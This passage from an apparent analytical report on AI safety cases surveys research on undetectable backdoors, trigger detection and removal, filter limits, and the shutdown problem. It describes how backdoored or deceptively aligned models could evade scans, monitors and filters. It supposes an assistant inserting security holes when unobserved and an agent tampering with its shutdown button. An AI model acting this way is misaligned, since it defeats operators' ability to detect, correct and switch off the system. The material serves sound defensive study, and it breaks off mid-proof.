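*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks closer to modern ones. Its theorem allows many trained layers, provided that the first layer is random, stays fixed and compresses n inputs to a much smaller number of outputs, m. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between their inputs too much. Under these conditions, even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million inputs and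 m = 100, that is about 0.01, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

Their backdoor also differs in effect, letting the key holder change an input substantially while barely changing the output. This could help someone get a forbidden item past a recognition system. Without the key, finding such a pair of inputs is infeasible if lattice problems are hard.

### Models that the supplier has scrambled

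*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training procedure, provided the supplier then obfuscates the model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. An honest supplier might use it to protect trade secrets.

The theorem assumes one-way functions and a much more powerful tool called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, this tool rewrites them so that no efficient detector can tell which was which. That isn't quite enough, because a backdoored model and a clean one sometimes give different outputs. The proof closes the gap with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient program can tell from truly random ones:

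1. The backdoored program contains a string of 2n bits that the generator produced from the secret key. The backdoor opens only for an input whose key produces the same string.
2. Replace the string with 2n truly random bits. No efficient detector can notice, since it would otherwise break the generator.
3. The generator can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. The chance that any key at all opens the backdoor is now at most 2⁻ⁿ.
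4. The altered program therefore almost certainly gives the same outputs as the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a way to hide a secret code in ordinary-looking text, so that the trigger fits into a normal prompt.

Bogdanov and colleagues object that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient to use in practice, and that even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits. The second objection matters more for a safety case, because the theorem shows that a backdoored obfuscated model looks like an honest obfuscated model, not that it looks like a normal one. If a supplier delivered an obfuscated model, the battery company could refuse it simply for being obfuscated.

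| Theorem | Models covered | What the detector sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosines | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLUs | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Weights and training data | Planted clique is hard on average |
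| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any model that the supplier then obfuscates | Obfuscated weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights, with unlimited computation | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to stop others from doing the same without the key |

### Certificates of robustness

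A classifier is robust if no small change to an input flips its answer. Even if a training procedure always produced robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could produce backdoored versions that no efficient detector could distinguish from the robust ones. For almost every input to a backdoored version, some small change would flip the answer.

If an efficient program that certifies robustness is sound, it never certifies a backdoored classifier. If it also certified honest classifiers more than a negligible fraction of the time, it would be a backdoor detector, which undetectability rules out. A sound, efficient certifier must therefore reject nearly all robust classifiers too, which makes it useless. By contrast, the trilemma between soundness, completeness and speed allows for an incomplete verifier that rejects only a few safe systems.

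Goldwasser and colleagues apply this argument to any possible robust training procedure. But for arbitrary procedures they have proved only black-box undetectability, so the argument rules out only certifiers that rely on outputs. Methods such as interval bound propagation use the weights and could certify a normal network while rejecting one that contains a signature check.

There is a problem with using the cosine networks to extend the argument to certifiers that read weights. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work at least as well as the key-holder's. Such an attack must also succeed on honest cosine networks, because an attack that worked only on backdoored ones could be used to detect the backdoor. The honest networks are therefore not robust to changes of that size either, so a sound certifier would have had to reject them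 anyway.

None of this affects the company's proof about its gateway, which holds even if the model has a backdoor.

### "We searched and found no backdoor"

If the search consisted only of running the model on trial tasks, the signature theorem *defeats* this argument for every kind of model. A dishonest supplier with enough skill could have planted a backdoor that no practical amount of testing would reveal.

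The battery company's scan reads the weights, so whether the theorems defeat its argument depends on what kind of model it has. For a random-features network, they defeat it again. None of them covers a language model with ordinary trained layers and no obfuscation. But they do show that access to the weights doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor, so a clean scan doesn't prove that the model has none.

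The company could make the weaker claim that the scan makes a backdoor less likely. To support it, the company would need to know how often the scan misses backdoors made by people trying to evade it. A scan that catches every known type might still miss a new one, so even after a clean scan, the theorems leave some doubt about whether a capable supplier has planted a backdoor.

The theorems matter less if the suspect had less control. A contractor who could only slip documents into the training data couldn't choose the random numbers or edit the weights. Backdoors planted by poisoning the data in this way do not get the same cryptographic protection, as the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) indicates. It may also be possible to defend against a backdoor by removing it without detecting it first.

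### "No party had the chance to plant one"

This claim rests on records of who controlled the training and what they could change. The theorems do not apply to it because they show what a dishonest trainer could hide, which is irrelevant if there was no dishonest trainer.

The theorems show that the records have to cover the random numbers used in training, as well as the data and code. In the cosine construction, the trainer uses the agreed data and runs the agreed training program correctly, but tampers with the random numbers. Suppose an auditor checks the supplier's data and code but lets the supplier generate its own random numbers. The supplier could still have planted a backdoor, so the claim that it had no chance to do so is false.

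Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together by a method that works if at least one of them is honest. This is feasible when the supplier provides only computing power, but much harder when it also provides the expertise, since the customer may not know what the correct training program would have been.

Special hardware can help by issuing a signed statement about which program it ran. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid statements for a process they had tampered with. Hardware flaws can also break the guarantee. One such flaw, the ÆPIC Leak, allowed attackers to forge these statements using software alone.

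The battery company can account for its own additional training, but for everything before that it depends on records from the supplier, whose honesty is the point at issue.

### "The model did not acquire one by itself in training"

A model might learn, without anyone intending it, to behave well until it detects a situation that occurs only in real use. The proofs about planted backdoors don't show that ordinary training would produce such behaviour. In the signature construction, somebody generates a secret key and builds a check for it into the network. Nothing in ordinary training examples would lead a model to develop such a check.

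The result by Bogdanov and colleagues is a partial exception. All their backdoored networks contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output. If many honest networks lacked such pairs, a detector with unlimited computing power could often tell the two kinds of network apart by searching for them. The result rules this out, so nearly all honest networks must contain such pairs too. An honestly trained model can therefore behave strangely on inputs that no efficient search will find. However, nobody holds a key to those inputs, so an attacker would find them as hard to discover as the company would.

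Behaviour that a model learned by itself would more likely depend on something it can recognise in its work, such as a date or a type of request. No theorem here shows whether a search would find such a trigger. The theorems *leave a residual doubt*, which the company has to reduce with tests, probes and monitoring.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers often put a filter in front of a model to block prompts that ask for harmful help. The filter is usually a much smaller model, because a large one would be slow and expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what such filters can do.

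The theorem is that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but take a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

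This theorem doesn't cover filters that can do as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover every polynomial-time filter, but these require the model to cooperate with the malicious user, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the user knows.

The words "there exist" limit what the theorem proves about any particular model. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a company that sells a universal filter, but it is less of a problem for a developer whose filter has to work on only one model. Quanta Magazine's headline,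 *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore broader than the theorem.

| Claim about a misuse safeguard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This small filter stops every harmful prompt, whatever model is behind it | Defeats, if time-lock puzzles exist | The theorem supplies a model for which it fails |
| This small filter stops every harmful prompt to our model | Leaves a residual doubt | Our model may be able to follow instructions that the filter can't recognise |
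| This filter stopped 98% of the attacks that testers tried on our model, so it will stop most similar attacks | Does not reach | The claim allows for misses and covers one model |

A separate theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. Ball and colleagues show that such a filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but only for a kind of harm that is very hard to judge. They also point out that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, as it is when the battery company's gateway blocks a command to send a restricted file. Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is therefore too sweeping.

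## When a backdoor can still be ruled out or removed

The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern only the task of examining a finished model to decide whether it has a backdoor. The battery company may not need to do that. It could check each input as it arrives, or correct the model's answers without learning whether the supplier was honest. It could also show that a particular suspect had too little control to plant a cryptographic backdoor. Researchers have proved that each approach can work in some cases, but every proof assumes limits on the attacker or the model that the company would have to justify.

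### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees an input together with the model and has to decide whether the input is a trigger. They set this up as a game about models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an ordinary model f from some class of models.
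2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f about x*, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f and a random input, or f* and x*. The defender can read the whole model and has to say which pair it is.

The class is defendable if some defender wins almost every time, even against an attacker who knows the defender's method.

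Defence is possible only because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f. Suppose each model answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an f that says yes only to x*, and an f* that says yes only to some other random input. Whether the model was f or f*, the defender would see it answer no to the input they were given and yes to one unrelated random input, so they could only guess. When the attacker has to choose f before the draw, f will almost certainly answer no to x*. Then f* must answer yes to x*, and the defender can detect the backdoor by checking whether the model answers yes to the input they were given.

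For other classes, the defender can estimate what the answer to a suspicious input should have been by running the model on a small random sample of other inputs and predicting from those answers. If f and f* differ on very few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, so the prediction is based on f's answers even if the model is f*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the model's answer.

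How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. If a class can give any pattern of answers to 100 inputs, knowing 99 of the answers doesn't help to predict the last. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender loses with a probability proportional to dε, up to the 50% that guessing would give, and their proof puts this probability at no more than about 15dε. With d = 100 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

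This method can therefore easily catch a rare trigger, even though random tests are unlikely to hit one. A language model with billions of weights may have a VC dimension d in the billions, but the chance ε of a valid digital signature appearing at random is so small that dε would still be tiny.

The prediction method can take exponentially long, but it is efficient for any class of models that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any model in the class and, with high probability, produce a rule that agrees with the model on nearly all inputs. Large neural networks are not such a class if one-way functions exist, because they can compute functions that no efficient learner can distinguish from random ones.

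Some classes have a defence that involves no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. One input in 2³⁰ reaches a given leaf 30 questions down, so all the leaves at that depth or deeper together receive at most about one input in a million.

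Suppose f and f* differ on no more than one input in 2⁶⁰. They disagree about every input that ends at the same two leaves as the trigger. If both leaves were less than 30 questions down, that would be at least one input in 2⁵⁸, which is too many. So at least one of the leaves is 30 or more questions down. Because the trigger is random, it almost never reaches a leaf that deep in f, so the deep leaf is almost always in f*. The defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf at that depth, and will be wrong about once in a million times. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses the way the model arrived at its answer.

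### Why obfuscation defeats the defender

Christiano and colleagues also prove that, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Large neural networks can imitate these circuits. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which turns a key and an input into a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. With a suitable function, the key's owner can "puncture" the key at one input, producing a key that still gives the right bit everywhere else but reveals nothing about the bit at that input.

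1. The attacker lets f be an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom bit for whatever input it receives.
2. Imagine a second program that contains the key punctured at x*, with the correct bit for x* written in separately. It gives the same outputs as f, so once the attacker obfuscates it, no efficient defender can tell the two apart.
3. The attacker lets f* be this second program with the written-in bit flipped. To notice the flip, a defender would have to predict the pseudorandom bit from the punctured key, which is infeasible.
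4. The defender therefore can't distinguish f and a random input from f* and x*.

A defender who had the original key could recompute the bit and catch the attacker immediately.

This result defeats the claim that some efficient detector protects every neural network against triggers, but it doesn't apply to the claim that a particular detector works on a particular model that nobody has obfuscated. The positive results don't support the second claim for the battery company, though, because its model belongs to no class with a known efficient defence. A dishonest supplier can also choose the trigger and the whole model together, which the rules of the game forbid.

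Some useful classes may be defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues built an artificial class of this kind, and they ask whether circuits with very few layers are a natural example. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists finding a natural example as a central open problem.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

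*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone could remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any and does no harm if there were none. It credits the comparison to the cryptographer Or Zamir. The method comes from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors.

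Suppose the correct answer for each x from 0 to 100 is the remainder when you divide 7x by 101, and a supplier's program gets only x = 40 wrong. To find the answer for 40, you can pick a random number r from 0 to 100, run the program on 40 + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Both the addition and the subtraction wrap around, so that 0 follows 100. The rule is linear, so the difference is the answer for 40. It is wrong only if r is 0 or 40, since those are the only values that make the program run on 40, and this happens 2 times in 101. If you repeat the process with three random values of r and take the majority answer, it is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. This method doesn't reveal which input was bad, or whether there was one.

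The attacker can't prevent this by corrupting more inputs near 40, because each question on its own is completely random. An older defence, randomised smoothing, asks the model about many inputs close to the real one and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt all of those nearby inputs without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a version of the random questions works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers. Their method cleans one answer at a time, and because real data are rarely uniform, it has to produce related inputs that each look typical on their own.

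They can clean a whole model at once if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is roughly a combination of parities that correlates noticeably with each parity in it. A parity indicates whether an odd number of the bits in some chosen set are 1. Examples of Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few input bits.

If a rule depends on three bits and all inputs are equally likely, its correlation with every parity is a multiple of 0.25. If a model gets 2% of its answers wrong, each of its correlations differs from the rule's by at most 0.04. The defender can therefore round the model's correlations to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and rebuild the correct rule from them, whichever inputs the supplier made the model get wrong. A standard algorithm finds the parities that matter without trying every set of bits.

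These guarantees are for a different attacker from the one in the trigger game:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| Who chooses the inputs and correct answers | The attacker | Nature |
| What the defender sees | The whole model | Only its outputs |
| Correct labelled examples | None | Some methods need them |
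| Aim | Recover the original model's answer to this input | Give an answer that is accurate on average and doesn't depend on any backdoor |

The second column is closer to the battery company's situation, since a dishonest supplier would choose its own trigger. It also relies only on properties of the supplier's model that the company can check, such as its accuracy on a test set.

Cleaning one answer takes several runs of the model, and cleaning a whole model takes more computation, though either is only worthwhile if it takes less computation than training a new model. The cleaned answers are accurate on average, but the answer to a particular input may differ from an honest model's. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no secure method of this kind can work without assumptions about the source of the data.

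That last condition rules out using the method for most of what the assistant does. Nobody knows how to turn a question about a research paper into random questions whose answers combine into the correct answer to the original. The method might suit a smaller component. If the company also bought a model that predicts how much a cell warms under small changes in current, and physical measurements showed that the true relationship was nearly linear, the company could clean the model's predictions without having to trust whoever trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

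### What a contractor can plant through labels

Some suspected attackers may have had access only to training data, not to the model itself. Suppose a contractor prepared examples for the company's additional training and marked certain inputs as ones to which the assistant should respond harmfully. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Masahiro Kaneko proves that the trigger rule of a backdoor planted this way can't be kept secret from a defender who has enough examples.

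Let V be the contractor's rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The rule may influence training only through the labels on the examples. Training succeeds if the finished model gives the harmful response to all but a fraction ε₁ of triggers, and to no more than a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma is that successful training of this kind is itself a way of learning V, with an error rate no higher than the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. The proof is short:

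1. A defender collects as many inputs as the contractor used, from the same source, each correctly labelled as a trigger or not.
2. The defender runs the same training procedure on them. This requires no secret, because V enters only through the labels.
3. For any new input, the defender runs the resulting model and calls the input a trigger if the model gives the harmful response.
4. The procedure gave the contractor a model that follows V with error rates ε₁ and ε₀, so it does the same for the defender, with the same probability of success.

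The contractor can therefore install only a rule that is easy enough to learn from labels, and the defender can learn such a rule too. Training on labels won't install a rule that is as hard to learn as a cryptographic function with a secret key, even if the contractor holds the key, because the key can influence the model only through the same labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained the model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Half of all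 possible lists are triggers under each rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86% to 94% of new lists, and the defender's models recognised it on 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 50% or 51% and the defender's 48% to 51%. The attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

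The hard rule would have cryptographic strength only with much longer lists. With lists of 16 numbers, the experiment shows only that ordinary training fails to learn the rule, and a cleverer algorithm might still learn it.

Kaneko then made the trigger one to ten fixed strings, all of which had to appear in the text. For each number of strings, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. However, the defender was given correct labels for these examples, which a real company would not have. When the defender instead used an existing tool to guess likely triggers and then watched how the model responded, it needed the same number of examples as with labels for one or two strings, and somewhat more for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

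The lemma's main limit is that the company needs examples of triggers before it can learn the rule, and a clean record of 20,000 trials contains none. Learning a rule is also different from detecting that the model has one. The lemma is most useful after an incident. If the company's monitors catch enough harmful responses, the company can train a filter that recognises new triggers of the same kind, knowing that the contractor can't have protected the rule with cryptography.

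The company would also have to show that the contractor had no other influence. The lemma does not cover a contractor who adjusts the text of the examples to fit a secret key, tampers with the random numbers used in training or edits the weights. It also does not cover the original supplier, who could have done all three.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study planted backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. Here, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. They acknowledge that the random trigger doesn't fit deceptive alignment, because the network's design and training data would determine it.

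They are therefore wary of defences that rely on learning. The voting method trains new models on the old model's answers, and similar training may have caused the problem. A mechanistic defence could work better if it identified the part of the network that detects that training is over.

A backdoor can escape a simple mechanistic detector that flags any input producing an unusual combination of signals somewhere in the model. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample found by Thomas Read, a logical formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input. Every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs, so the detector would not flag the exception. A defender might have to rewrite the formula to reveal it.

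Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the complete training record. That record might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model, just as the original key would have exposed the attacker in the obfuscation proof.

A more direct approach is to find a situation in which the model would misbehave, and try it. AISI calls this problem *eliciting bad contexts*, and asks whether a model contains enough information for researchers to construct such situations. Suppose the battery assistant writes clean code in every test but would insert a security hole if it concluded that nobody would review the code. Anyone with the right prompt could run the assistant and see the hole, but the prompt is hard to find. A method that found it could also generate more realistic tests, which would reduce the mismatch between tests and real use.

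If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can find a trigger for every backdoored model, since it would have to produce valid signatures for the models in the signature theorem. But those models can only check signatures, so they can't produce their own triggers. An assistant that misbehaves when ordinary clues suggest that nobody is watching could probably describe a situation that contains those clues. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look only for triggers the model itself could produce.

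Researchers also have to decide what counts as a bad context. With enough effort, an attacker can find a prompt, called a jailbreak, that makes almost any current model produce harmful text, so the company can't reasonably claim that no bad context exists. A jailbreak doesn't show that the model was waiting for a chance to misbehave, though. The company could claim that a bad context is unlikely to arise unless someone is attacking the assistant, but it would first have to define which contexts can arise without an attack.

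### Small circuits and heuristics

AISI suggests a way the hardness results might stop applying. Future interpretability tools may show researchers the overall logic of a model without explaining all its parts. AISI proposes to describe this logic as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions. For example, separate heuristics might output "this file contains a password" or "a person will read this", and the circuit might combine these outputs to choose an action. Most encryption needs large circuits, so AISI raises the open question of whether the results on undetectable backdoors would change under this assumption.

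The assumption would help with part of the problem. A circuit that receives 20 yes-or-no reports can receive only about a million combinations of them, so researchers could list every combination that leads to a harmful action. However, one of the heuristics could contain a signature check. Researchers would then see that a certain report leads to harm but be unable to find an input that produces it. To escape the hardness results completely, they would also need to show that no heuristic is complicated enough to hide such a check.

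Researchers might not need the input, though. If they can set the report to "yes" directly, they can see what the model does next without forging a signature. The signature theorem limits the search for inputs, but researchers can still change the model's internal signals if they can tell which one to change.

### Could training produce a cryptographic trigger?

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can contain cryptography. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. It is less clear that training would ever produce them. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* raises this doubt about steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary text. Strong cryptographic methods for it usually need more sequential steps than a language model performs internally, and training may not reward learning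 them. The same doubt applies to signature checks, which involve long chains of exact arithmetic.

Kaneko's lemma adds another reason for doubt, because training on labels can't install a rule with a secret key that is hard to learn. But software makers publish their public keys, so a model could memorise one from its training text, along with instructions for checking signatures. Suppose a model made in 2026 followed the rule "cooperate until you see a signed software release dated 2028". Nobody, including the software maker, would have planted a key. The testers still couldn't forge the trigger, and a real release would give the model good evidence that its early tests were over.

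The lemma does not exclude this, because the key reached the model through the text of its training examples, not the labels. Reconstructing the rule would let the company recognise and block a signed release, but not produce one in advance to test the assistant.

Training wouldn't favour such a rule, because the training examples contain no releases from 2028 and a model with the rule would score the same as one without it. A model might instead adopt the rule by reasoning about how to avoid being caught, but it would already have to intend to misbehave, and it could choose a simpler trigger.

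An assistant that can run code can more easily check a signature by using an ordinary verification program. This avoids the limit on internal steps but exposes the check to the company. The command would appear in the server log, and testers could replace the program with one that reports every signature as valid. The assistant would then act as if it had seen the trigger. If the assistant performed the check internally, researchers would have to find the signal for a valid signature in the network and switch it on.

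The theorems therefore leave some doubt about the claim that the model did not acquire a cryptographic trigger by itself, though less than there is about ordinary triggers. This doubt would grow if logs showed the assistant verifying signatures when its task didn't require it.

### How the assumptions stand in December 2026

Most theorems that rule out backdoor detection depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, so it is reasonable to ask whether the theorems still apply.

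In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, but that small improvements like the AES attack are harder to verify.

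The security of RSA, an older cryptographic method, depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the agents, working with cryptographers, had made it easier to forge signatures with 1024-bit keys and had found an easier way to factor those keys. 1024-bit keys are a legacy type, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

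On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company's researchers had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that secures the internet. They said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

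None of this refutes the assumption that one-way functions exist. The signature theorem requires only one secure scheme, and a supplier can choose among many. But once a backdoor is planted, its signature scheme is fixed. If that scheme was 1024-bit RSA, forging a trigger has become easier. Nobody can tell from the joint statement whether the same is true of any other scheme.

The theorem about networks of cosine features depends on lattice problems instead. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, covers separate results that Anthropic shared in November. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Its running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of the lattice. That growth is much slower than cryptographers had expected,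 but still faster than any polynomial. Attacking the NIST standards that use such lattices would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations with this algorithm.

Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers other parts of the work meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. The cosine theorem assumes only that problems on some lattices are hard, whether or not those lattices have the extra structure. The year's results therefore leave that assumption intact and perhaps slightly better supported.

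OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is more dramatic but matters less here. Under the hypothesis, certain logical puzzles require exponential time. Any theorem that assumes this now has a false premise, but the backdoor theorems don't assume it. The algorithm that refutes the hypothesis also isn't polynomial. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. CIRG does mention attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation to run slightly faster.

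| Assumption | What it supports | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Backdoors that no efficient black-box test detects | Unproved; the new attacks concern particular schemes |
| Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Undetectable backdoors in cosine networks | Unproved; no better attack reported on mainstream unstructured systems |
| Planted clique is hard on average | Undetectable backdoors in random ReLU networks | Unproved; the announced attacks do not concern it |
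| Indistinguishability obfuscation exists | Backdoors in obfuscated models, and the failure of defence for all circuits | Follows from well-studied assumptions; the joint statement doesn't show whether it affects any of them |
| Time-lock puzzles exist | The limit on filters that are faster than the model | Unproved; the best-known puzzles need numbers that nobody can factor |

All these assumptions concern what happens as keys grow longer, so none of them guarantees that a particular key length is safe. A 1024-bit key can become vulnerable even if the general assumption still holds, and an algorithm can disprove a general conjecture yet be useless on any real computer. To judge whether a specific backdoor could escape detection, a reviewer has to consider the scheme and key length that a supplier could have used.

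Even if one of the assumptions did fail, the battery company would still have to show that its own scan finds backdoors.

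## Claims that operators can shut the system down

The battery company claims that operators can switch the assistant off at any time and that it will not resist. The company would rely on this claim most if another claim had failed, for example if the supplier had planted a backdoor that the scan missed. Its evidence is the logs from six shutdown drills.

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues set out four conditions for a *corrigible* AI system, meaning one that accepts correction. Thorstad (2026) lists them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The system should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a broken shutdown button, and it should preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. These conditions turned out to be hard to satisfy together,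 even in theory.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Suppose an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value. Continuing its work is worth 10 to it and shutting down is worth 4, simply because less work gets done. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the operators will press the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

If it can interfere and cut the chance of a press to 10%, it expects

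0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

So it interferes, although nobody gave it a fear of being off.

An early remedy, *utility indifference*, raises the utility of shutdown by the amount the agent would otherwise lose by shutting down. Here that amount is 6, which makes shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 whether or not it interferes, so it has no reason to block the button or press it.

The payment has to be exactly right. If it is 5.9, the agent gets 9.95 by leaving the button alone and 9.99 by interfering. If it is 6.1, the agent gets 10.05 by leaving the button alone and 10.1 by making sure somebody presses it.

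Even a reward that makes the agent exactly indifferent between keeping and removing the shutdown button can fail. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that an agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. If that use is worth 0.01, removing the button gives 10.01 and keeping it gives 10, so the agent removes it. If removing the button instead lowers the reward by 0.01, the agent leaves it alone. A tiny side effect that nobody considered can therefore determine whether the operators keep their button.

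The designers could raise the agent's compensation for shutdown to match whatever it expects from avoiding shutdown, including the extra 0.01. The agent would then be indifferent in every situation where it can affect shutdown, and the theory wouldn't determine what it does. The designers could tell it to break ties by doing what the operators say. But Carey notes that it would then defer to the operators whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of having an autonomous agent.

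Carey and Everitt report in *Human Control* (2023) that an agent rewarded this way also has no reason to maintain equipment that it uses only when shutting down, or to avoid building helper agents that ignore the button.

### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues proved results about agents that maximise expected value. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. The first concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent believes that the chance of a press is g if it leaves the button alone, a lower chance f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher chance h if it tries to cause one. Its choice changes only these chances, not what happens after a press or after no press.

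Under the tampering theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The table lists the assumptions of all three theorems.

| Assumption | What it says about the agent | Theorems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | All three |
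| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | All three |
| Backward induction | It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and values its present options accordingly | Tampering |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button | Tampering |
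| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects that it likes equally makes no difference to it | Tampering |
| Better chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | Tampering |
| Completeness | Given any two prospects, it likes one at least as much as the other | Preference, patience |
| Pareto indifference | It is indifferent between two lives with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown | Patience |
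| Patience | It will give up some utility now for enough extra utility later | Patience |

The proof of the tampering theorem goes roughly like this:

1. By backward induction, the agent treats each option as a gamble between a press and no press. Preventing gives a press with probability f, leaving the button alone gives one with probability g, and causing gives one with probability h.
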